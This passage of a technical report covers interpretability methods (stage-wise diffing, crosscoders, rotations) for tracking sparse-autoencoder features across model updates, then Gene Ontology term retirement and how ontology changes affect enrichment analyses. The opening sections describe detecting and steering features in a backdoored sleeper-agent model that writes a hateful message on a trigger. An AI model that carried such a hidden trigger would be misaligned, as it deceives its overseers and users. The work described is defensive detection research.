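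- **Text first.** They added the sleeper agent's training text to the data, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations.
- **Model first.** They switched to the sleeper agent's activations, then added its training text.

On each path, they computed the cosine between a feature's decoder direction before and after the second step. On the text-first path, a feature that responds only to the new text has already turned by the time the model changes, so its cosine is close to 1. Likewise, a feature that responds only to the new model has a cosine close to 1 on the model-first path. If both cosines are low, the feature depends on the new model and the new text together, as one would expect of a feature involved in the trained behaviour.

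Only 169 features, fewer than one in a thousand, had both cosines below 0.7. Claude classified 12% of them as relevant to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them made the model write the hateful message without the trigger. Switching off that feature alone didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features did.

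In a control, the researchers used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude judged 17% of the features in the same region relevant, although this model had never learned the behaviour and steering with those features didn't produce it. The method therefore finds features affected by an update, but also many false positives.

The cosines could help a laboratory decide which labels to check first after an update, but they don't establish whether a feature's meaning has changed. A cosine could be low because the whole representation rotated during fine-tuning, which Bricken and colleagues point out could happen without any important change in how the model works. A feature's meaning could also drift while its cosine stays high. The count of 169 leaves out features that rotated on only one path, so it understates how many labels need attention.

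Other researchers have also applied the method. *Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reproduces it on a small model trained on children's stories. All training and experiments took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* studies how a language model adapts to images by fine-tuning SAEs from Llama 3.1 8B on the activations of a model that also processes images.

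### One list of features for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for two or more models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe the design. For each token, it takes the activation vectors $x^A$ and $x^B$ from models A and B and computes a single activation for each feature:

$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + c_i\bigr)$$

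It then uses the same activations to copy both vectors, but with a separate decoder for each model:

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B$$

The directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ belong to the same feature from the start, so nobody has to match them afterwards, and the two models can have unrelated axes. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \bigl(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\bigr)$$

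The decoder directions can have any length, and their lengths show which model uses the feature. Similar lengths mark a feature as shared. If one is close to zero, the feature looks exclusive to the other model.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that it pushes small directions toward zero. Suppose $d_i^A$ has length 1. Giving $d_i^B$ a length of 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the combined length $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, the increase would be only 0.005, so there would be little pressure to remove the small direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the combined length doesn't produce exclusive features.

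Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had low or even negative correlations. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

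A crosscoder makes it easy to compare two models, but it doesn't preserve an existing vocabulary. It's a new dictionary with its own numbering, so someone still has to match the old SAE's features to it.

### When shared features look exclusive

Some features that appear to be exclusive are artefacts of the penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

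In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the model where it is weaker. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and its feature fires at 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the best decoder length $n$ for a concept of strength $s$ minimises

$$(s - n)^2 + 0.8\,n$$

which gives $n = s - 0.4$, or zero if that is negative. The chat decoder gets a length of 0.6 and the base decoder gets zero. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of the strength.

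In latent decoupling, a crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one exclusive to each model. A shared feature with length 1 in both models adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, when it fires at 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with length 1, also add 2 when they both fire at 1, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder may learn the pair instead of the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

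Their test, latent scaling, checks whether an apparently chat-only feature $j$ also helps to describe the base model. It finds the multiplier

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum \|\beta\, z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y\|^2$$

summed over many tokens. To detect shrinkage, $y$ is the part of the activation that the other features fail to explain. The test computes $\beta$ for the base model and for the chat model and divides the first by the second. In the example above, the ratio is 0.3. To detect decoupling, it repeats the calculation with the crosscoder's copies of the activations as $y$. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

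They compared two crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 100 active features per token. The one trained with the usual penalty had 3,176 features that looked chat-only, but most failed the test. The other used BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise decoder length, and produced fewer chat-only features, most of which passed. BatchTopK removes the penalty that causes shrinkage, and it discourages decoupling because one shared feature takes up less of the limit on active features than two exclusive ones.

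The Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder used the ordinary penalty, so some of its exclusive features may be artefacts too. BatchTopK is better at separating shared from exclusive features, but its features may be less reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests of ordinary SAEs, fewer BatchTopK features than ReLU features reappeared when the SAE was retrained with a new seed.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address another problem. Exclusive features fire about ten times as often as shared ones and tend to mix unrelated topics. In artificial data, the difference in firing appeared when the crosscoder had too few features. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more cases to be equally useful. To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts, with identical decoders for both models and a penalty 10% to 20% as strong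 as on other features. When they then compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, most of the exclusive features had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the sleeper agent's expected behaviour.

### Later checkpoints and newly trained models

A model may change much more between distant checkpoints of its original training run than during fine-tuning, which usually involves far less training. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared step 3,000 of Pythia-70M's training with the final step, 143,000. At layer 3, an SAE's explained variance was 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on but −0.86 on the other, which is worse than always predicting the average activation.

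McCann then tried to undo the change with a single rotation. Let each row of $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ hold the two models' activations on the same token, with the averages subtracted. The best rotation is

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \|A_{\text{new}}\, O - A_{\text{old}}\|_F$$

where $O$ can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles. For example, if a concept points along (1, 0) in the old model and (0, 1) in the new one, the old encoder row (1, 0) gives zero on the new activation (0, 5). After a quarter turn the activation is (5, 0) and the encoder gives 5. On the two Pythia checkpoints, one rotation raised the explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73.

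The size of the rotation shows how far the axes turned. For a space with $d$ dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

$$1 - \frac{\|R - I\|_F^2}{2d}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. McCann measured a distance of 16.81 between the checkpoints in a 512-dimensional space, which gives an average cosine of 0.72. An average direction would therefore just pass the usual threshold of 0.7, yet the dictionary as a whole had stopped working.

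However, the fitted rotation can exaggerate the change. McCann also compared two checkpoints of a tiny model trained on sequences of brackets. At the input, the rotation was almost as large as a random one, but the old dictionary still explained at least 90% of the variance without being rotated. The inputs there probably vary along only a few directions, which leaves the rest of the rotation poorly determined.

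Separately trained models appear to have unrelated axes. Across nine Pythia-70M models with different random seeds, the average distance was 31.99, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.001. Old dictionaries failed at every layer from the third onwards, but after rotation they explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

A rotation can't connect models whose activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead use an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They initialized a larger model's SAE with weights transferred from a small model's SAE, which cut the compute needed for training by up to 50%. Features for meaning and features for structure transferred noticeably differently, so a laboratory can't assume all its labels will carry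 over equally well.

Crosscoders don't need a map because they never compare directions between models. Bricken and colleagues note that crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, whereas stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three tended to share features, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model differed from those of the larger two.

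### Do individual features carry over, or only their arrangement?

Good reconstruction after rotation doesn't show that the features have the same meaning. In McCann's bracket model, SAEs also reconstructed random noise well (0.94 to 0.98 at most sites) when the noise had the same average and overall spread as the real activations. So the rotated activations may match the real ones in average and spread without containing the same features.

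By the stricter test of firing patterns, rotation recovers some individual features but misses many. For the nine Pythia models, McCann compared each feature's activations in one model with its activations on the rotated vectors from another. The average correlation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. Without rotation, no layer had more than about 8% of features above that level.

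McCann also found decoder cosines above 0.9 between SAEs for different Pythia seeds, which seems to contradict this. If the axes of two models are related by a random rotation, two SAE features for the same concept should have a cosine near zero before the rotation is undone. The high cosines may be due to the SAEs starting from the same random weights and barely changing, since they were trained on only about 65,000 tokens.

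Lan and colleagues measured the arrangement of features more directly. They paired features by activation correlation, then compared the decoder directions using methods that ignore rotation. One method, SVCCA, finds the directions along which two sets of vectors vary most similarly and averages the correlations. It gave a score of 0.70 between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Another method, which compares the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other, gave only 0.195, so the broad arrangement agreed much better than the exact spacing.

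Features for related concepts sometimes kept their arrangement especially well. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. For features about countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the score was 0.39, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a typical comparison, these scores cover only about 20% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This filtering raised the scores. They also mention universal SAEs, which, like crosscoders, are used to find individual features that several models share.

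The evidence therefore supports keeping individual features after a mild fine-tune, with checks. After a new training run, it supports keeping only the broad arrangement of features and a minority of individual matches. Those matches need to be tested on more data before anyone transfers a label, because Lan and colleagues used at most 30,000 tokens in their main comparisons. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would be expected to fire about three times at most in a sample of that size.

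## How does the Gene Ontology change terms without breaking old records?

Between November 2022 and July 2025, the editors of the Gene Ontology (GO) added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173, about a tenth of the vocabulary (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, 2025). By June 2026, 38,263 terms remained, and there were 14.7 million annotations (Gene Ontology, release notice, *Important*, 2026). A reader who finds a withdrawn term in an old paper can still look up its meaning, because the editors follow rules about which parts of a term's record they may change and which they must keep.

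### What a term's record contains

GO covers three aspects of a gene product's role: its molecular function (what it does, such as catalysing a reaction), the biological process it contributes to (such as DNA repair), and the cellular component where it acts. Each term belongs to one aspect. The names of function terms usually end in "activity", so that nobody confuses the activity with the protein that performs it. The main parts of a record, with examples from Gene Ontology's own documentation, are these:

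| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | GO:1904659 |
| Name | D-glucose transmembrane transport |
| Definition | "Spindle microtubule": a microtubule that forms part of a mitotic or meiotic spindle, with one end anchored at a spindle pole |
| Parents | "Hexose biosynthetic process" has two: "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process" |
| Synonyms | "Ornithine cycle" for "urea cycle" |
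| Cross-references | "Cytosine deaminase activity" corresponds to entry 20605 in Rhea, a database of chemical reactions |

Ideally, a definition names the term's parent ("microtubule" in the example) and then says what sets the term apart from its siblings ("part of a spindle"). It should fit all the term's subtypes and nothing else. Because a term can have several parents, GO is a network rather than a tree.

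Each synonym has a scope, which can be exact, broad, narrow or related. For instance, "cell division" is a broad synonym of "cytokinesis", the narrower event in which the cell body divides. A biologist who searches for "cell division" will find "cytokinesis", but the scope shows that the two aren't equivalent.

### One identifier, one meaning

In the Gene Ontology, an identifier belongs to a term's definition rather than its name. *Guidelines for GO textual definitions* illustrates this with an invented term, GO:0000123, named "mouse" and defined as a small furry mammal. If the editors rename it "Mus musculus" and keep the definition, the identifier stays the same, and "mouse" can remain as a synonym. If they want "mouse" to mean a piece of computer equipment instead, they retire GO:0000123 and create GO:0000456 for the new meaning. A database that stored only names would lose the term after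 the renaming, and after the change of meaning its old entries about animals would appear to be about computers.

The OBO Foundry, which sets common rules for biological ontologies, has a similar test in its *Principle* on stable meaning. A term needs a new identifier if a new definition would substantially change the set of things it refers to. If biologists found 2,000 more proteins with a phosphorylated residue, "phosphoprotein" would keep its identifier, because they would only have found more examples of the same thing. Editors may also tidy the wording of a definition, but they have to judge case by case whether an edit changes the meaning.

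Editors also do not give a retired identifier to a new term. *Looking up obsoleted entities*, from the manual for OAK, a toolkit for querying ontologies, gives the general rule that a good ontology marks identifiers as obsolete and never deletes them. Because the old record stays in the file, its identifier is never available for reuse.

Under GO's guidelines, editors should withdraw a term only when changing its definition would make existing uses of it incorrect. Recent withdrawals go well beyond that. Editors have been reviewing whole branches of the vocabulary for about five years, and *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* lists other reasons for withdrawing terms, including that a term was redundant, complicated the structure for no benefit, or had few or inconsistent annotations. About 13% of the function terms and 9% of the process terms disappeared in under three years, but only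 about 2% of the cellular component terms did.

### Withdrawing a term

GO calls a withdrawn term obsolete. To make a term obsolete, an editor sets a tag in its record, puts "obsolete" in front of the name and "OBSOLETE." in front of the definition, deletes its links to other terms, and adds the reason. Gene Ontology's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, an older editors' guide, goes through these steps one by one. GO now also has written instructions for an AI agent that does this work. A copy in a public catalogue, SkillsMP's *term-obsoletion*, includes a model record, which has these fields:

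| Field | Content after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Identifier | GO:0000170 |
| Name | obsolete sphingosine hydroxylase activity |
| Aspect | molecular function |
| Definition | OBSOLETE. Catalysis of the hydroxylation of sphingolipid long chain bases. |
| Reason | Equivalent to "sphingolipid C4-monooxygenase activity" |
| Discussion | A link to issue 29717 in GO's public tracker |
| replaced_by | GO:0102772 |

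A withdrawn term's record keeps everything needed to understand an old citation but loses its parents and synonyms. The links to parent terms are removed because programs use them to group annotations and would otherwise keep treating the withdrawn term as part of the vocabulary. The agent's instructions call for moving useful synonyms to other terms, so that a search for an old phrase leads to a term still in use.

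The editor then must repair the terms that referred to the withdrawn one. Suppose A is part of B and B is part of C. If the editor withdraws B without a replacement, they record that A is part of C. If D replaces B, A becomes part of D. The OBO Foundry's automatic checks report an error if an obsolete term still has links in either direction.

### When can software apply the replacement?

GO used to put suggested replacements for old terms in a free-text comment, which people could read but programs could not reliably interpret. In 2006, it began to offer a file with separate tags for them, as Gene Ontology's *Changing to OBO 1.2* announced. The `replaced_by` tag points to one term that can replace the old one everywhere, so a program can swap the identifiers in a database without using any other information about each annotation. The `consider` tag lists terms that might fit, which someone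 has to evaluate by hand, according to OAK's manual.

GO:0000005, "ribosomal chaperone activity", shows why. The term covered products that help ribosomes assemble correctly but are not part of the finished ribosome. Editors withdrew it because it described a class of gene products and a biological process, although it was in the function part of GO. "Chaperone" named the kind of protein and "assembly of ribosomes" named the process, but the definition didn't specify what the protein does to another molecule. The record lists three terms to consider:

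| Term | Aspect | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| GO:0042254, "ribosome biogenesis" | process | The product helps to make ribosomes |
| GO:0044183, "protein folding chaperone" | function | The product binds a protein or complex to help it fold |
| GO:0051082, "unfolded protein binding" | function | The product binds an unfolded protein |

The two function terms have slightly different definitions. The definition in *CV Term Report* (2026), from the fruit-fly database FlyBase, includes helping a protein to fold, while the one in *unfolded protein binding*, from the fission-yeast database PomBase, covers only binding.

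Suppose curators had annotated two proteins with GO:0000005, each based on one paper. The first paper reported that cells without the protein build defective ribosomes, which supports "ribosome biogenesis" but doesn't show that the protein binds anything unfolded. The second reported that the other protein binds a ribosomal component in a test tube and helps it fold, which supports "protein folding chaperone". A program given only the identifier couldn't distinguish the two cases. Someone has to reread the papers, and may find that one annotation should become two, or that none of the three terms fits.

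An automatic replacement can still lose detail. The OBO Foundry reserves replaced_by for exact replacements, but GO doesn't always use it that way. The record for GO:0051085, reproduced in GONUTS's *obsolete chaperone cofactor dependent protein refolding*, has a replaced_by tag pointing to "protein folding". A correct annotation stays correct after the swap, because a protein involved in the narrower process is also involved in the broader one, but it no longer includes the dependence on a cofactor. Someone who needs that detail has to keep the original identifier as well.

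### Merging, and a pointer that broke

Until 2022, editors could also merge two terms that meant the same thing. Under the procedure in Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms*, the editor kept one term, usually the one with the better name, definition or position in the network, although age and number of annotations could also count. The other term's identifier became an "alternative ID" in the kept term's record, and its name became a synonym.

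One merge could require others. If X merged into Y, and GO also contained "regulation of X" and "regulation of Y", those two terms would then mean the same thing and have to merge too.

Merging two terms kept the old identifier working but discarded most of the old record. Anyone who looked up the old term reached the remaining one and found no separate entry with the old definition. A reader needed an archived release to check whether the two definitions had differed slightly. Editors now make the redundant term obsolete, which preserves its definition, and add a replaced_by tag that directs software to the remaining term.

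Merging could also break a pointer that an editor had added earlier, as happened in a case that the merging guide includes as a warning. GO:0048126 was already obsolete, and its replaced_by tag pointed to GO:0030722. An editor then tried to merge GO:0030722 into GO:0007312.

| Stage | Where GO:0048126 points | Status of that identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merge | GO:0030722 | A term in use |
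| After the attempted merge | GO:0030722 | Only an alternative ID of GO:0007312 |
| After the repair | GO:0007312 | A term in use |

The middle row is the problem, because a program following the pointer would look for a record called GO:0030722 and find none. GO runs automatic checks on proposed edits, and here they failed with two errors, a duplicate identifier and a missing definition. The editor had to change the record of GO:0048126, which nobody had meant to touch, so that it pointed to GO:0007312.

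The editors' main program makes this kind of mistake easy because its usage tab, which lists the places where a term appears, leaves out consider tags. Editors have to search for those separately. Even without merges, they would still need to search, because a replacement term can itself become obsolete. If they didn't update the older pointers, a program would have to follow a chain of retired terms to reach one in use.

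### Splitting an ambiguous term

Sometimes one term covers two meanings. The agent's instructions give the invented example of "leg development", defined as the development of an appendage on which an organism walks, with "limb development" and "appendage development" as exact synonyms. Vertebrate limbs and insect legs are different structures, so the editor retires the term and creates two others. "Limb development" covers the appendages of four-limbed animals, which evolved from fins, and "insect leg development" covers those of insects. (The example gives both new terms the same placeholder identifier, an evident slip, since each needs its own.)

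The obsolete term keeps its old, flawed definition. Not all of its synonyms carry over unchanged. For example, "limb development" becomes the name of a new term, and "appendage development" becomes a related synonym of that term because it was never an exact synonym.

For many annotations to "leg development", the gene's species would determine which new term applies. A mouse gene's annotation would move to the term for four-limbed animals, and a fruit-fly gene's to the term for insects. Spiders are neither, so a spider gene would need a third term or a broader one.

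Splitting a term can take a lot of work. GO used to have terms such as "methylated histone binding" for proteins that attach to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. These terms were too vague because proteins attach to histones for different reasons. Some add a chemical mark ("writers"), some remove one ("erasers"), and others recognise an existing mark ("readers"). The editors replaced the binding terms with terms for these activities, and Aleksander and colleagues report that curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

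Retiring a term can also move annotations from one aspect of GO to another. The editors retired the process "DNA methylation on cytosine" because it duplicated a molecular function, the activity of the enzyme that attaches the methyl group. They moved many of the genes to a more informative process term instead of simply pointing the old annotations to that function. The process term covers how DNA methylation helps pack stretches of DNA into a compact, inactive form.

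### Mapping to other vocabularies

GO's cross-references link its terms to entries in databases that change independently of GO. In a recent overhaul of the enzyme terms, the editors updated more than 2,000 cross-references. Some led to entries that had become obsolete in Rhea or in the Enzyme Commission's classification, and others were ambiguous. GO now checks automatically that each cross-reference leads to a valid identifier, but this check can't detect a link to an existing entry with the wrong meaning.

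A bare cross-reference also doesn't specify how closely two entries correspond. According to the documentation of SSSOM, a format for exchanging mappings, the usual cross-reference tag has no clearly defined meaning, while formally declaring two classes logically equivalent is too strong for near matches. SSSOM therefore uses four types of match from an existing web standard. Entries in an exact match are interchangeable for most purposes, while those in a close match are interchangeable for only some. A broad match leads from a narrower entry to a broader one, and a narrow match does the reverse. The step from "chaperone cofactor dependent protein refolding" to "protein folding" is a broad match, but the replaced_by tag can't show this.

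Each mapping is a row in a plain table. In an example from SSSOM's documentation, a curator maps "apple" in one food vocabulary to "apple (whole)" in another:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| From | KF_FOOD:F001, "apple" |
| Degree of match | exact |
| To | FOODON:00002473, "apple (whole)" |
| Justification | a person made the mapping |
| Author | the curator's permanent researcher ID |
| Confidence | 0.95 |
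| Comment | Another entry would also cover sliced apples, but the first vocabulary contains only whole ones |

The justification is useful because mappings with the same degree of match can rest on different evidence. Another example, on SSSOM's project page, lists a human and a mouse term for abnormal fat tissue as an exact match, justified only by the similarity of their names. A user who doesn't trust matching by name can filter out such rows. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (2022), which introduced the format, gives the lack of this information as one reason mappings made by people and by software are hard to combine.

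### Checks, notices and releases

Before retiring a term, an editor checks where it is used. Curators may have annotated genes with it, other GO terms may refer to it, and it may appear in automatic rules such as InterPro2GO, which assigns GO terms to proteins according to their families. If a rule still contained a retired term, software would keep producing new annotations with it, so the editor reports such uses to the people who maintain the rules. Other ontologies may depend on the term too. The agent's instructions give the example of "meiotic cell cycle", which appears in definitions in the Cell Ontology and in a vocabulary of fission-yeast traits. The maintainers of these ontologies need enough warning to adapt.

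The editor then sends a notice with the reason for the proposal, the number of experimental annotations affected, a link to a public discussion and a deadline for comments, which is seven days in GO's template. If nobody objects by the deadline, the editor assumes agreement. The OBO Foundry's *Principle* on notification likewise recommends announcing planned withdrawals at least seven days before the release in which they take effect, and a note published with that release doesn't count. A week is short for a group that has to reread dozens of papers. Editors can open a separate ticket for annotations that need review and link it to the discussion of the term.

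The edits reach most users in dated releases. Gene Ontology's *Download the ontology* recommends the monthly release over the daily snapshot, and GO archives each release so that anyone can retrieve the vocabulary as it stood on that date. Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the release in every published analysis. Including a permanent link with the date helps readers catch errors in the date. Their article dates the earlier of the two releases it compares to November 2025, which is after the journal accepted the article, but the link beside that date leads to the November 2022 release.

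GO keeps its identifiers more stable than its file names and addresses. The June 2026 release came with lists of all changes to terms and annotations, but it also renamed the annotation files and moved them to new folders. Where possible, the old addresses were to redirect until September and then stop working. A script that downloaded the files from a fixed address could therefore break even though every identifier was still valid.

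### An AI agent that retires terms

Much of this work is searching, reading and careful copying, and GO has begun to delegate some of it to AI. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that by late 2025 the consortium had deployed an agent to help research and create terms, with separate software to validate its changes, and was still evaluating the results. The instructions for retiring terms, which SkillsMP's *geneontology* dates to 31 March 2026, are more specific about what the agent may do alone.

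If an editor supplies an equivalent replacement that looks reasonable, the agent can skip a detailed study of the consequences and repair the links. It must not merge terms. If someone asks for a merge, the agent should assume that they want the term made obsolete with a direct replacement.

In harder cases, the agent lists every annotation that uses the term directly. It goes through the papers behind them one by one, checks whether each annotation is still valid, and then recommends a more specific term, a broader term or removal. It has to support each recommendation with an exact excerpt from the paper and post the analysis in the public discussion, where curators can check it. If it is unclear what to do, or the effects on other terms look too large, the agent should leave the term alone and post its questions.

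The requirement for excerpts addresses a problem found in an earlier test on several ontologies, including GO. Language models wrote some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. Automatic validation can catch a broken pointer like the one in GO:0048126, but not a well-formed definition with the wrong meaning.

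## Has this kept biological results comparable?

GO's permanent records keep old papers readable, but repeating an old paper's analysis with the current GO may give a different result. Most biologists use GO through a statistical test called enrichment analysis, whose result depends on the versions of the vocabulary and annotations they use.

### How enrichment analysis works

Many experiments produce a list of genes, such as those that are more active in patients than in healthy people. Enrichment analysis looks for GO terms that occur in the list more often than expected by chance. Suppose 200 of 20,000 annotated genes have the term "immune response". A random list of 100 genes would include one of them on average, and only about one such list in 140,000 would include eight or more. If the experiment's list of 100 genes includes eight, the biologist concludes that the experiment has something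 to do with immunity.

Suppose an older version of GO has only 30 genes annotated with "immune response", and just one of them is on the list. About 14% of random lists would contain at least one of those 30 genes, so the finding is no longer statistically significant, although the experiment and the gene list are the same.

Edits elsewhere in GO can also change the result. A gene annotated with a narrow term counts towards all the broader terms above it, so removing a link changes the counts for terms that nobody edited. The test also becomes stricter as the number of terms grows. Under a common correction, if only one term out of 1,000 stands out, its probability must be below 1 in 20,000. With 10,000 terms the limit is 1 in 200,000, and the eight immune genes would no longer be enough to pass.

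### A flu response that appeared in 2012

*Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed old data with yearly versions of the Gene Ontology from 2004 to 2015. The data were 104 gene lists covering 92 diseases, drawn from more than 23,000 human samples. One list contained 967 genes whose activity changes in influenza. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, so "response to interferon-gamma" should be enriched in this list, but it was enriched only with versions from 2012 onwards.

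The Gene Ontology (GO) had no such term until March 2008. Up to 2011, only 15 human genes had the annotation, and two of them were on the influenza list. Even against a background of 20,000 genes, about one random list in six would contain two or more of the 15. In 2012 the number of annotated genes rose to 87, probably because of the research that followed the 2009 flu pandemic.

Older terms had similar problems. Biologists had linked the cell cycle to cancer since the 1960s. "Cell cycle" had been in GO since 2001, and 386 human genes were annotated with it in 2004, but it wasn't significant for either of two cancer lists until 2008. Many other terms for these cancers were significant in some years but not others.

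Tomczak and colleagues compared each result with the one from March 2015 using the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms the two results share divided by the number of distinct terms that appear in either. The median across all the diseases was 0.27 with recent annotations and the 2004 vocabulary. It was 0.10 or less with a recent vocabulary and annotations from 2010 or earlier.

These scores exaggerate the disagreement. The influenza list had 4 significant terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015, so the index could not have exceeded 4/112, or about 0.04, even if all four early terms had still been significant in 2015. The combination of a 2004 vocabulary with 2015 annotations is also one that no biologist would have used in either year.

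### How much of the old result survives?

In *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses*, Groß, Hartung and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data on genes favoured by natural selection in primates and rodents. An earlier study had found enrichment results "surprisingly stable". They scored the agreement between two results as twice the number of shared terms divided by the total number of terms in both. For rodents, 8 of the 23 significant terms from 2007 remained in 2010 and no new ones appeared, so the score was 16/31, or 0.52. They then grouped neighbouring terms and counted a group as surviving if at least one of its terms did.

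| What changed between 2007 and 2010 | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary only | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Annotations only | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Both, with related terms grouped | 1.00 | 0.875 |

Grouping makes sense because a biologist would often draw the same conclusion from two neighbouring terms. But the rule is lenient, since the rodents' "response to stimulus" group lost 13 terms and still counted as surviving. The two versions should also match, because updating only the vocabulary changed the primate result more than updating both.

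Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis ran the largest test, on 2,573 published gene lists (*Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data*, 2018). They analysed each list with the Gene Ontology version closest to its publication date and again with the January 2018 version, using vocabulary and annotations from matching dates. The average number of significant terms rose from 21 to 110.

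To find out how much overlap chance would produce, they compared the early result for one list with the late result for an unrelated one. They called a list stable if its own early and late results were more similar than 95% of these unrelated pairs. 53% of the lists were stable.

| Age of the list | Lists | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 640 | 71% |
| 10–12 years | 960 | 55% |
| 12–16 years | 973 | 38% |

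The standard is low, because even a Jaccard index of 0.01 could pass, so failing it is more informative than passing. For nearly half the lists, at least 5% of unrelated pairs were as similar as the list's own old and new results. Neither a list's length nor the number of annotations its genes had was much help in predicting which lists would be stable.

### A coronavirus study that used a three-year-old GO

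Recent papers can have the same problem if their software uses an old copy of GO. *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology and its Impact* (Chen, Takes and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a widely cited 2020 study of which human proteins bind to those of the virus that causes COVID-19. The 2020 study reported the version of its analysis tool but not of GO, and the tool's GO data was from 2017.

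Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with GO from September 2017, March 2020 and September 2023. For each of 17 viral proteins, they compared the 20 most strongly enriched terms. Their Jaccard scores convert into these numbers of shared terms for four of the proteins:

| Viral protein | Shared by 2017 and 2020 | Shared by 2017 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nsp9 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Nsp2 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
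| Nsp12 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| N | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

By 2023, 13 of the 17 proteins had a score below 0.5, meaning each shared at most 13 of 20 terms with its 2017 result. But the drift doesn't always increase with time. For four proteins, including Nsp12 and N, the 2017 result was closer to the 2023 result than to the 2020 one.

Again, comparing exact terms overstates some of the changes. Nsp9's partners were enriched for RNA transport in 2017 and later for nuclear transport and the location of RNA, which are related to it. A biologist might still have planned a different next experiment, since only one specific term was the same.

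### When the terms stay and the links change

In 2019 GO's editors reorganised the cellular component branch. They removed broad terms such as "cell part" and "membrane part" and put most of the branch under two headings, "cellular anatomical entity" and "protein-containing complex". In *Structural Changes in Gene Ontology Reveal Modular and Complex Representations*, Valverde, Vidiella and colleagues (2025) compared 40 versions of GO from 2009 to 2024 and found that 96% of the branch's terms survived the reorganisation but about half of its links disappeared.

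Suppose a structure used to be listed as a kind of "membrane part" and is now listed as a kind of "cellular anatomical entity" that is part of a membrane. Its identifier and definition are unchanged. But a program that follows only "is a kind of" links will no longer count the structure's genes towards any membrane term, while a program that also follows "is part of" links still will.

Valverde and colleagues counted only the first type of link, so the loss of half the links overstates how much information disappeared. Chen and colleagues counted all types of link and found that the total number in the branch fell by less than 3% between 2015 and 2021. But only 35% of the links found in either version were in both.

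The reorganisation also affects programs that calculate how similar two terms are from their positions in the network. Valverde and colleagues conclude that citing a GO version isn't enough, and that software should also account for how the structure has changed. They didn't reanalyse any gene lists, so it's unclear how many published conclusions the reorganisation would alter.

### What permanent identifiers can and can't do

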